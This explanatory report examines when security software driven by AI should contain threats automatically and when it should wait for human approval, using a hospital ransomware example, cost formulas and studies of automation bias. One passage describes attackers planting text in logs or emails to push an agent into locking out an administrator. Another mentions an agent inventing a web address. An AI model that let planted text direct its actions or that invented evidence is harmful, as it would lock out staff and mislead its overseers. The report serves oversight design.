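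| Expected loss if it waits | 0.6 × 9,700 = £5,820 | 0.6 × 20,000 = £12,000 |

Given the same evidence, the software should isolate the laptop immediately but wait for a person's approval before disconnecting the server. The laptop's threshold is so low that even a weak alarm would justify isolating it. Wrongful isolation does so little harm that the hospital could be wrong about W by a factor of ten and still reach the same answer.

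The rule can also be written in terms of odds: act immediately when p / (1 − p) is greater than D / W. At Microsoft's 99% precision, the odds are 99 to 1, so immediate action is better unless a wrongful containment does at least 99 times as much harm as the wait. In Canale's simulation, 14 of 16 automatic containments a day hit real attacks, so the odds were only 7 to 1.

Both figures are averages, but the rule applies to each alert separately. The averages include many obvious attacks, while the difficult decisions concern the weakest alerts that still trigger an action. Canale's stricter policy took two fewer actions a day and made 0.7 fewer mistakes, so only about two-thirds of the looser policy's extra actions were correct, which is odds of about 2 to 1. This estimate rests on very few cases, but it shows how far the odds for a marginal containment can fall below the average.

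A language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for p. Canale tested two Gemini models' confidence using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Several smaller models that Canale trained for the task gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. The hospital would get a better estimate of p by counting how many past alerts of each kind turned out to be real.

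### A slower or less reliable reviewer

W depends on how long the answer takes. As a rough illustration, suppose that the intruder's time of spreading follows an exponential distribution with CrowdStrike's mean of 29 minutes. The chance that they spread within *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/29), which gives 16% for five minutes, 64% for 30 minutes and 87% for an hour. If W rises in proportion to that chance, the break-even points move as follows:

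| Wait for an answer | Laptop | File server |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 3% | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 2% | 75% |

A faster approver makes waiting more attractive, but the decision for each machine barely changes. Immediate action is still better for the laptop, and waiting for approval is still better for the server unless the evidence is strong. However, the table holds D fixed, and a slow SOC may also raise D, because the people who approve a containment are usually the same people who would notice that it was wrong and undo it. If nobody at the hospital looks for an hour, waiting for approval gives an intruder an extra hour, while acting without it may leave wards without documents for an extra hour.

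Reviewers also make mistakes, and they can make two kinds. Let *f* be the share of wrongful containments that the reviewer approves, and *m* the share of correct ones that she rejects. Let *M* be the further loss when she rejects a correct one and the attack goes on. Waiting now has an expected loss of

p × (W + m × M) + (1 − p) × f × D

and acting at once is better when

p > (1 − f) × D / ((1 − f) × D + W + m × M)

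Suppose the hospital's analyst approves 30% of wrongful server disconnections and rejects 10% of correct ones, and each wrong rejection leads to a further £200,000 of damage. Review then saves an average of 0.7 × £80,000 = £56,000 per wrongful disconnection proposed. The wait and the wrong rejections together cost an average of £40,000 per real attack, so the break-even probability is 56,000 / (56,000 + 40,000), or 58%, down from 80% with a perfect reviewer.

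At a 60% chance of attack, this makes the expected loss slightly lower for acting at once than for waiting. Acting at once still has an expected loss of £32,000, but the expected loss from waiting rises from £12,000 to £33,600. Waiting has lost its advantage because the analyst stops fewer mistakes and adds some of her own, not because the software has become better at recognising attacks.

In the extreme case, she approves everything, so f is 1, m is 0, and the break-even probability falls to zero. Her review then delays every real containment and prevents no wrongful ones, so the hospital would lose less by letting the software act immediately.

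## Do people who approve plans catch the bad ones?

The last calculation assumed, for illustration, that the hospital's analyst approves 30% of wrongful server disconnections. The real rate is unknown, because controlled tests that give professional SOC analysts deliberately bad plans are hard to find. Experiments on other people and other tasks suggest that reviewers catch most simple mistakes but miss many that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

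To stop a bad plan, an approver has to notice that something is wrong. She also needs enough time and knowledge to confirm it, for example by phoning the administrator whose account the plan would disable. And she must be free to refuse, even when a manager is waiting for an answer.

Suppose an approver notices 70% of bad plans, can confirm the fault in 80% of those, and refuses 90% of the ones she confirms. She stops 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%, of all bad plans. Training her to notice every bad plan would raise that only to 72%.

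### Two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead an approver to follow bad advice, such as restoring the file server before anyone has copied it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if the hospital's plan never mentions the administrator's password, she may not notice the omission because nothing in the plan prompts her to object.

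The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on following bad advice. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and had to decide whether the value shown above each table, "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves so that they could control the mistakes.

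| Mistake in the suggested value | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real number from the table, but for the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

People missed most of the rule-breaking values even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. This result appears to depend on a single difficult table, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the difference between a wrong digit and a broken rule matters for response plans. A command with the wrong disk name is like a wrong digit, while a plan that restores a server before copying it breaks a rule that the approver has to know and apply.

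Beck and colleagues also made disagreeing more work for half of the people, who had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This group missed more real mistakes than the others but also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was no worse. If refusing a plan means writing a new one, the hospital's analyst will probably refuse fewer plans, both good and bad.

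A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. Attitudes mattered more, as people sceptical of AI missed fewer mistakes than people who liked it.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, and some people would have misread the tables anyway. The results therefore show how often reviewers miss a machine's mistakes, but not how often the suggestions were the cause.

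### Phishing emails and intrusions

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to identify intrusions in records of network traffic. Each person judged some examples alone and others with help from a language model that answered questions.

| | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails found | 100% | 91% | 94% |
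| Phishing warnings that were correct | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusions found | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion warnings that were correct | 100% | 73% | 78% |

People working with the model found more intrusions than people or the model found alone, so they were not simply copying it. Across both tasks, they corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times and abandoned a right answer after bad advice only 8 times. In another 14 cases, they kept a wrong answer despite good advice.

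These counts depend on how often the advice was bad, so they can make following bad advice look like a minor problem. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions, uses a better measure, the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person also made. In the intrusion task, only 13% of the model's answers were wrong, or roughly six over 48 sessions. People abandoned a correct judgement to follow bad advice five times. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that when the model was wrong, people often followed it.

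In the phishing task, people's odds of following the advice were almost five times as high when it was worded confidently. Response plans tend to consist of firm instructions such as "disconnect the file server", even when the diagnosis behind them is uncertain.

None of the participants was a professional analyst, and each judged only two intrusion samples with the model's help. They always did the intrusion task without the model first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are far behind current ones. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but that would give reviewers less practice at finding them.

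### Experts doing their own kind of work

Experts may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Other studies of this kind did find bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Most of the remaining studies used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome, or gave experts an unfamiliar task.

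*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared soldiers in training at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task in which an AI gave advice. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for factors such as age and earlier performance.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. They made an estimate, saw an AI's, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

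The study found automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That total includes assessments where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases with bad advice must be higher. Time pressure made the errors from automation bias larger, but the rate stayed at about 7%.

Reviewing a containment plan also involves more than one kind of work. Neither the night-shift analyst nor the duty manager is an expert in all of it, so each reviews part of the plan as a non-expert.

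Research on professional analysts has mostly examined other questions. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of the use of language models in security work, cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22% to 26% faster with AI, although experts were about 26% slower on one response task. It notes that the evidence does not separately measure the effort of correcting wrong output. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a test with 40 people, including 15 practitioners, as future work.

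Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. As these practitioners delegated more to language models, they became less concerned about false alarms and more concerned that people would miss attacks by relying too much on the model. The interviews show what practitioners expect to go wrong but don't measure how often it happens.

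### What analysts do with recommendations at work

The most detailed field data come from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software agent built for a university's SOC. The agent gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could search the university's systems but not change them. Six analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026.

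The analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%, so they often accepted its evidence while rejecting its conclusion.

The analysts were more willing to refuse than the 69% suggests. In 38 cases the agent judged the alert harmless and recommended nothing, so they had nothing to refuse. They deleted the recommended action in 34 of the other 70 cases, almost half, twice because someone had already carried it out.

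Many disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the agent lacked. For example, the agent was unsure about 15 alerts for a kind of connection that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed them as harmless because students at the university often set up such connections, a fact that wasn't in any system the agent could search.

The results are less reassuring about attacks the agent might have missed. When analysts changed its verdict, they made it less serious 34 times and more serious only twice. They never added an action the agent had left out, and the published counts imply that they accepted its verdict on all 38 alerts it judged harmless. Those alerts may have been harmless, as most alerts are, or the analysts may have overlooked whatever the agent overlooked. Nobody investigated the alerts independently, so the study does not show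 which explanation is right.

The conditions also favoured careful review. Managers allowed only experienced analysts to take part, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the agent and used an unofficial system at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues point out that trust might change if managers formally approved the system. A hospital that buys such a system, expects all its analysts to use it and counts the alerts they close might see fewer refusals.

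These recommendations were written in a report, and readers could not carry them out by pressing a button. Comparable figures for containment actions are harder to find. Companies tend to publish how much work passes review but not how much fails. For example, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review. Without the number of rejected changes, this figure is weak evidence of how well the reviewers catch bad ones.

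### Why a high approval rate is not proof of carelessness

Even a complete approval rate would leave the main question open. Suppose the hospital's software proposes 2,000 plans, of which 100 are bad:

| Approver | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1,900 | 0 | 95% |
| Refuses one plan in twenty at random | 1,805 | 95 | 95% |
| Approves everything | 1,900 | 100 | 100% |

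The perfect approver stops every bad plan and the random one stops five, yet both have the same approval rate. A 95% approval rate could therefore mean excellent software with a careful approver or ordinary software with a careless one. To distinguish these two cases, the hospital has to know which plans were bad.

### When one system supplies both the evidence and the plan

An approver's check is most useful when its errors are independent of the software's. At the hospital, one system might build the timeline, diagnose the attack and write the plan. If the system overlooks a server, both the timeline and the plan will omit that server, and the analyst may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

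Suppose the software overlooks a compromised machine in 10% of incidents. If the analyst reads only the software's timeline, she has almost no chance of finding the machine, so the miss rate stays at about 10%. If she reviews the same plan but also searches the original logs and finds four out of five such machines, the rate falls to 2%.

Summaries can omit evidence that the software has collected. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or added inaccurate ones. An approver is also unlikely to see alerts that a model closed before the summary was written.

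Her knowledge from outside the system is therefore especially valuable. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers at night. Anyone who knew the backup schedule could spot the mistake, however convincing the model's account was. At the university, analysts filled gaps in the agent's evidence by hand on 12 of the 108 alerts.

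### Do the proposed remedies work?

One remedy is to have approvers form their own view before they see the recommendation. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies*, people rely on AI more when they see its advice first, and forming a view beforehand can lead to more accurate decisions. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes a tool for investigating alerts, warns that experienced analysts may then ignore good advice. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones.

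Before showing its analyst the plan, the hospital could ask her to write down which machines and accounts she thinks the intruder controls and what she would do about them. This takes a minute or two. It should especially help her catch omissions, because an analyst who has written "change the administrator's password" is more likely to notice that the plan doesn't include it. However, none of these studies tested this on response plans.

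The software could also show the alternatives it rejected. *ContextBuddy* goes further and presents evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending any of them. But more text alone is not enough. *From Text to Trust* added a language model's analysis to an AI's predictions about people's incomes and reoffending. The analysis did not significantly change users' accuracy or how often they followed bad advice or ignored good advice. If the same model writes the plan and the case against it, both may also lack the same evidence.

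Showing analysts the original evidence has better support, although not as a way to catch bad plans. At first, the university's agent described its search results in words, and analysts used it on only three alerts in about four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the pages where the agent had found its information, which let analysts check a claim quickly without repeating the search. Analysts used the agent on the remaining 105 alerts, and the typical final report kept almost all of its draft.

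This shows that analysts used the drafts more, but not that they caught more mistakes. The agent once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Screenshots make such inventions easier to find, because the analyst can see that the invented fact isn't on any of the pages. They help less with omissions, since there is no screenshot of a search that nobody ran.

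Software can also withhold its advice when it is unsure (selective prediction). In a study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from bad advice but increased the number of missed cases. A SOC risks the same increase. Of the 40 alerts that the university's agent called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. They may well have been right, but in most cases an uncertain verdict clearly did not lead them to assume an attack.

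Simple changes to procedure may help as much as software changes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of SOC research, concludes that a clear structure for investigations improves analysts' consistency and results. For plan approval, that structure could be a short list of questions, such as whether someone has copied each machine and what the plan leaves out. Beck and colleagues suggest that one person judge whether an answer is wrong and another correct it. The hospital's analyst could then refuse a plan without writing its replacement, though Beck and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

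### Testing an approver with harmless bad plans

A SOC can measure how many bad plans its approvers catch by deliberately inserting some. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally giving reviewers a wrong but harmless action and intercepting it before it runs. If the records show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the organisation should treat the system as one that acts without approval of each action, regardless of its settings. The proposal is part of a working draft for banks and similar firms, and the draft reports no results from such tests.

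At the hospital, a test plan might isolate a laptop that no evidence connects to the attack, restore a server before anyone has copied it, or leave a stolen password in use. The last kind is essential because it tests whether the analyst notices a missing step, while the other two test only whether she follows bad advice. A fixed program has to block every test plan even if she approves it, and no test should arrive while she is dealing with a real intruder.

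An approver who catches every bad plan in a small test may still approve many others. If she approves a share *q* of bad plans, the chance that she catches all *n* in the test is (1 − q)^n. The table shows the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is a reasonable upper limit for the share she actually approves.

| Tests, all caught | Share of bad plans she might still approve |
|---|---|
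| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 60 | up to 5% |

At one test a month, 30 tests would take a single analyst two and a half years. A team of ten could complete them in three months, but the combined result might hide one person who approves everything. The results also apply only to faults like those in the tests, so easy tests would overstate how well analysts catch bad plans.

An approver who refuses every plan would pass every test of whether she catches bad ones. The hospital therefore also has to estimate how often she refuses good plans, which it can do by having a second analyst review a sample of her refusals later. The break-even rule needs both this rate and the rate at which she approves bad plans.

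Ordinary records of how long approvals take add some information. An approval two seconds after a five-step plan appears is a warning sign, because nobody can read the plan that fast. Longer times are harder to interpret. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly. When the researchers adjusted for other factors, slower people missed fewer mistakes but rejected more correct values. At the university, the time from opening an alert to closing it ranged from about two minutes to five days, because it included time analysts spent on other things.

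An approver who edits a plan has engaged with it, but one who makes no edits hasn't necessarily ignored it. Some of the university's analysts wrote their own instructions for the agent's reports. The typical report then kept 98% of the draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions, probably in part because the drafts already had the layout the analysts wanted. Refusals are most useful when the approver records a reason, because a colleague can then check whether she found a real fault.

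### Do approvers lose their skill?

An analyst who only reviews plans may gradually become worse at investigating incidents, and then at recognising a bad plan. There is little evidence for this in SOCs. Hsu and colleagues cite research on automation and driving, which found that people who supervise a capable machine become slower and less engaged. This loss of attention may end when they do the work themselves.

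Near the end of the university study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). This shows dependence, but the same analyst also said the agent left more time for studying alerts in depth. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, people who began with the model's help did better when they later worked alone. But they judged only six emails, and people who began alone also improved, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than from the model.

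New analysts may never learn to write log searches at all. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that a product now writes them for him, so "I don't need any technical knowledge". An analyst without that skill will find it hard to check a plan against the original logs.

None of these studies measured how well analysts worked unaided before and after months of using such a tool. A SOC could measure this by having each analyst regularly investigate a few old incidents without the tool. Everyone who used the agent at the university had already worked in the SOC for at least six months, so the results don't cover beginners.

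## Which actions should wait for approval?

Approvers miss some bad plans and delay the good ones, so an organisation has to choose where their approval is worth the wait. People who do this work disagree. Some want a person to approve every action, while others want approval only for actions with serious consequences. Still others would let software act and have people review the results later.

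Thurner and colleagues heard opposing views in their interviews with practitioners. One analyst thought automated response actions were too risky and doubted they were feasible. Another thought acting late was riskier than a language model's mistakes. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," this analyst said, because an administrator can unlock it the next day.

The 25 people interviewed were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three testers who play attackers, and six managers or security chiefs. All of them volunteered and had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some opinions concern models that are now old. The two analysts' opinions show that people in the job disagree, but not which opinion is more common.

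### The case for approving everything

One argument for requiring approval for every action is responsibility. A security chief asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the managers or the vendor would answer for a model's mistake. The chief said that customers whose files an attacker had encrypted "won't care about fancy tech". With prior approval, the organisation can at least name someone who looked at the action before it ran.

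Another argument for approval is that attackers can manipulate the software. It reads emails, logs and web pages, and an attacker may have written some of that text. In an interview with IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the technology firm Dariel, warns that such text can push an agent towards a particular action. An intruder at the hospital could plant evidence against the only administrator on duty so that the software locks her out. An approver who phoned the administrator would probably discover the trick.

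Requiring approval delays the response and takes up reviewers' attention. Slankamenac points out that an organisation can automate a whole investigation and still have the response waiting for one person. If the hospital's analyst has to approve every log search and every blocked address, she has less attention left for the request to disconnect the file server. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that this could lead people to skip one review because the tool has been working well, then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it.

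### The case for acting first

The software should be able to lock most accounts without waiting for approval. A clerk who can't log on for a few hours loses some work, while an intruder with a few extra hours may reach the whole network. Locking the administrator's account should wait for approval, because she is the person who would normally unlock it and the hospital can't wait until the next day for her to regain access.

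Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports a vendor's argument for automatic response, that people respond more slowly at night and at weekends while attacks do not slow down. SentinelOne says its software investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts in one weekend, each within minutes. The announcement doesn't include how many of those investigations led to containment or how many verdicts were wrong.

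SIRP's *autonomous security does not mean uncontrolled security*, also from a vendor, argues that centres run by people have the least control, because analysts judge similar cases differently, leave decisions undocumented, depart from playbooks under pressure and lose information when shifts change. These are fair criticisms, and a written rule is easier to inspect than an analyst's habits. But software also repeats its mistakes. A faulty rule may isolate every laptop that installs a harmless update, whereas an analyst who misreads the update isolates one before a colleague corrects her.

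Most of the practitioners interviewed wanted language models to risk false alarms rather than miss attacks, because a missed attack does more harm than an unnecessary check. That advice depends on a person checking the alarms. If each alarm triggers containment, a model tuned this way will cut off more innocent users.

### Approval according to consequences

Slankamenac would let software act without approval when the action has limited impact and is easy to undo, such as isolating one laptop. The software would have less authority over actions that have wider effects, are harder to reverse or change who has access to what. It would need approval for some actions and should never be able to take others. Senior managers would decide which services must not be interrupted, and accept that perhaps one or two per cent of the automatic actions on other services will be mistakes that someone has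 to reverse.

This is the most convincing of the three positions, because the harm from a wrong action and the harm from waiting both vary greatly between actions. It also takes more work than it seems to. Kohgadai (2026), in *Automated Remediation in the SOC*, a vendor's blog post, observes that a team can let software quarantine phishing emails for years because the conditions are narrow and recovery is easy. When the team tries to automate ending a user's sessions or isolating a machine, the exceptions multiply and the project stalls. Somebody has to know the consequences of each action in advance, and at the hospital nobody had recorded that the wards depend on the file server.

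### Three ways of dividing authority

Several schemes try to turn this principle into levels. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapt the levels used for self-driving cars. At Level 0 people do everything, and at Level 1 software advises. At Level 2 it acts after a person approves, at Level 3 it acts alone except in unusual cases, and at Level 4 people only audit it. A formula gives the suitable degree of autonomy:

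A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the software, each between 0 and 1. The two λs are weights. Trust depends on the software's past performance, how well it explains itself and how uncertain it is. A result of 0.4 to 0.6 means Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 means Level 3, and 0.9 or more means Level 4.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and disconnecting the file server has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.9. With trust at 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675, which falls in a gap between two levels. With trust at 0.9, it is 0.935, so the software may disconnect the ward documents without asking anyone. High trust cancels out almost any risk in this formula. If the software earned that trust by isolating laptops, its record is weak evidence of how it will handle servers. The formula also has no term for the harm caused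 by delay, which is the main reason to let software act alone.

Mohsin and colleagues tested an AI assistant in simulated attacks on a port, using 55 virtual machines. It worked mostly at Level 2 and gained more freedom as analysts came to trust it. The researchers report that the average time to respond fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and that analysts sometimes had to reverse unintended blocks. The exercise shows that a team can work with changing levels, but not that the formula puts each action at the right level.

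*SENTINEL-RL*, a September 2026 design, sorts actions into tiers by whether the team can reverse them. Reversible containment runs after an automatic check, while irreversible actions wait for an analyst. The paper classes disconnecting a machine as irreversible, even though reconnecting one usually takes a single command. Another passage contradicts the tiers by requiring a person's click before any change to the infrastructure. The experiments don't settle which actions should wait, because the part of the software that the researchers trained could only choose between four kinds of search and a final verdict. They tested how well it found attacks and how quickly it produced a recommendation, but reported no test of the tiers.

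Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026) sets a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action. In a summary published by SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser distinguishes five kinds: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent might read mailboxes without approval but need approval for each deletion. The matrix is a table with a row for each type of work, and each row lists an accountable person and an expiry date.

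In the matrix, an action counts as writing if the software can undo it completely without a saved copy. Restoring a server is deleting, because it overwrites what was there. Ending a suspicious program is also deleting, because it erases the contents of the program's memory, which may be the only evidence. Isolating a laptop and disconnecting the file server are both writing, so the matrix distinguishes them by how much damage a mistake could do and whether someone can reverse it before the damage spreads.

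| | Mohsin and colleagues | *SENTINEL-RL* | Security Autonomy Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | Complexity, risk and trust | Reversibility | Kind of action, possible damage and speed of reversal |
| Isolating a laptop | Automatic from Level 3 | Waits for approval | Waits at first, then automatic after a good record |
| Evidence | An assistant in simulated attacks | Tests of detection and speed, not of the tiers | None, a proposal with invented examples |

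### What vendors say customers can choose

Commercial products offer similar choices, according to their vendors. SentinelOne says that customers decide where its AI acts alone and where it stops for a person, and that they can trace and override every action. When it announced the workflow features, the company expected them to become generally available later that quarter.

D3 Security's *Security Operations Glossary* describes a product in which the customer chooses one of four modes for each class of work, and the risk of each command determines whether it needs approval. If the product cannot get the evidence needed for an investigation, it passes the case to a person. Vijilan's *Governing Autonomous Response* recommends basing the approval requirement on the action, the type of machine or account, and the software's confidence. It would always require approval for actions on critical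 systems and executives' accounts, however confident the software is.

None of these descriptions includes figures for wrongful containment under different settings, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration on its own systems, including what happens when an approver doesn't answer. It also matters whether the product enforces the setting through the agent's instructions or through its permissions. Slankamenac notes that an agent will probably obey an instruction such as "don't disable a privileged account without approval", but that an organisation that really cares should withhold the permission until someone approves.

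### A rule for the hospital's plan

The break-even rule from the comparison of waiting and acting can combine the considerations that these schemes treat separately. Software should act at once when the odds of a real attack exceed D / W, the damage from a wrongful action divided by the loss from waiting. The damage itself depends on reach and reversibility:

D = n × h × t + K

Here *n* is the number of people who lose access, *h* is the hourly harm to each person, *t* is the number of hours until someone reverses the action, and *K* is the harm that reversal cannot repair. The amounts below are invented but match the earlier example.

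| | Isolate the laptop | Disconnect the file server |
|---|---|---|
| People affected (n) | 1 | 400 |
| Harm per person per hour (h) | £100 | £100 |
| Hours until reversal (t) | 3 | 1 |
| Permanent harm (K) | £0 | £40,000 |
| Damage if wrongful (D) | £300 | £80,000 |

A time limit makes automatic action safer. If isolation ends after one hour, the laptop's D falls to £100. A time limit does little for the server, because half of the damage is permanent.

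Restoring the server differs from isolating the laptop in both the damage a mistake can do and the harm from waiting. A wrong restoration can destroy recent files and evidence that hasn't been copied, but the harm from waiting, W, is close to zero. If copying the server takes two hours, the approver can read the request in that time without delaying recovery. When waiting does no harm, the action should go to the approver even if the evidence is nearly certain.

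The rule fails if someone enters the wrong numbers. The inventory that lists the file server as storage for letters and rotas would suggest a very small *n*. The hospital could instead count how many accounts used the server in the past week, which the logs already show. It should also follow Vijilan's advice and set a fixed limit, so that the software never disconnects a heavily used server on its own. The plan would then work as follows:

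| Step | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | The software, without restarting any machine | Memory may disappear during a wait, and an extra copy does little harm |
| 2. Isolate the laptop | The software, for up to one hour, with review afterwards | A mistake affects one clerk, and an intruder may spread within minutes |
| 3. Disable the administrator's account | The software, after five minutes, unless a person stops it | The intruder has the password, but a phone call may show that the administrator is at work |
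| 4. Disconnect the file server | The analyst and the duty manager | A mistake can harm patients on any ward that uses the server |
| 5. Restore the server | The same two people, once the copy exists | A mistake is permanent, and the wait costs almost nothing |

These choices interact, because isolating the laptop immediately warns the intruder, who can still use the administrator's password for five minutes. The software could block the account from the file server when it isolates the laptop, and leave the full lock until the end of the five minutes. The block might interrupt a backup, but the team can run it again.

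### When reversible actions add up

When many laptops are isolated at once, the total harm rises much faster than the number of laptops, because the number of people affected and the reversal time *t* both increase. Suppose a software update makes a harmless program read stored passwords, and the same detection rule fires on forty ward laptops. Each isolation is reversible, but if two technicians each need ten minutes to check and reconnect a laptop, the last one returns after three hours and twenty minutes.

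The forty alarms are also hardly better evidence than one, because if the update made one false, it probably made all of them false. Zeltser's example row would let software isolate at most five workstations per incident. That limit helps only if the software groups the forty alarms into one incident. If it opens forty incidents, it can isolate all the laptops without exceeding the limit. A hospital-wide limit, such as five automatic isolations an hour, avoids this problem.

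In a real outbreak, the sixth infected laptop would then have to wait for approval, possibly while ransomware spreads. The limit should therefore trigger an urgent call. The person who answers should be able to raise the limit for that incident after checking that the alarms have different causes or that the attack is real.

Some combinations of actions can also leave no one able to undo them. If the software locks one of two administrators' accounts, the other administrator can unlock it, but if it locks both, there may be nobody left who can unlock either. Similarly, if the software isolates the machine that staff use to lift isolations, they may be unable to lift any. Before each action, a fixed program should check that someone could still undo that action and all the others in force.

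### Who approves at night, and what if nobody answers?

The request to disconnect the file server needs approval from both the hospital's analyst and the duty manager, even at two in the morning, because neither can judge the whole request alone. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues about a similar rule, under which two people must approve new playbooks before release.

Two approvers are harder to reach than one. If each answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. With a named deputy for each, the chance that someone answers for both roles rises to about 98%, assuming that people miss calls independently. But one telephone failure could make them all unreachable. During the attack on Ireland's health service, staff lost email and networked phones, so requests should go to mobile phones that don't depend on the hospital's network. Approvers also need accounts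 that the intruder is unlikely to control, or the intruder could use the stolen administrator password to reject the plan.

A timeout should match the action. For the administrator's account, silence lets the lock go ahead. For the restoration, silence should never count as agreement, and the request simply stays open. The file server is harder, because both doing nothing and disconnecting it can cause serious harm. The hospital could use this sequence:

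1. At once, the software asks the analyst and the duty manager.
2. After five minutes, it calls the deputies of whoever has not answered.
3. After ten minutes, it takes a smaller step that the hospital has authorised in advance, such as blocking the server's traffic to outside addresses.

The smaller step makes it harder to steal documents and lets the wards keep reading them, but it does not stop an intruder from encrypting them. Making the documents read-only might prevent encryption, but ward staff could not save anything. If an intruder takes an average of 29 minutes to spread, an illustrative figure, there is a 29% chance that the intruder has already spread by the ten-minute mark. If the hospital regularly reaches step three, it needs more people on call.

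### When an approval expires

An approval should cover a particular version of the plan and record the facts it depends on. For the restoration, these might be the server's identity, the date of the backup, the estimated date of the break-in and the existence of a copy. If an investigator finds that the intruder broke in before the backup was made, the approval lapses and the software requests a new one.

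If every new log entry cancelled an approval, no approval would last long enough to use. The hospital could limit the triggers to a newly affected machine or account, an earlier break-in date, or a change to the action itself. A time limit is also useful, because circumstances may change without leaving a log entry. For example, disconnecting the server may be tolerable at 3 a.m. but dangerous at 8 a.m., when the day shift needs its documents.

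When an approval lapses, steps that have not started should wait, but containment already in place should stay. Lifting the laptop's isolation because the intruder has reached a second server would make matters worse. A person should decide whether to continue a half-finished restoration, since stopping it could leave the server unusable. The software should therefore check the approval again just before it starts the restoration.

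If isolation is limited to one hour, someone needs to be warned before the hour ends so they can extend it if the evidence still points to an attack, or reconnect the clerk's computer if it doesn't.

### Approving part of a plan

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, distinguishes between approving each action, which a person can accept, reject or change, and approving a whole plan, which then runs as a batch. The hospital needs something in between, because its containment steps are urgent and its recovery steps are not. The approver could decide on steps one to four together and leave the restoration for later.

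Approving only part of a plan can produce a plan that nobody proposed. If the duty manager refuses to disconnect the file server but the restoration stays in the plan, the team may restore a server that the intruder can still reach. The plan should therefore list what has to happen before each step. When someone rejects or changes a step, the software should hold every step that depends on it, run the policy verifier again and show the approver the result. It should also show any problem that the rejection leaves unresolved, such as "The intruder may still have access to the file server."

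### Undoing an action

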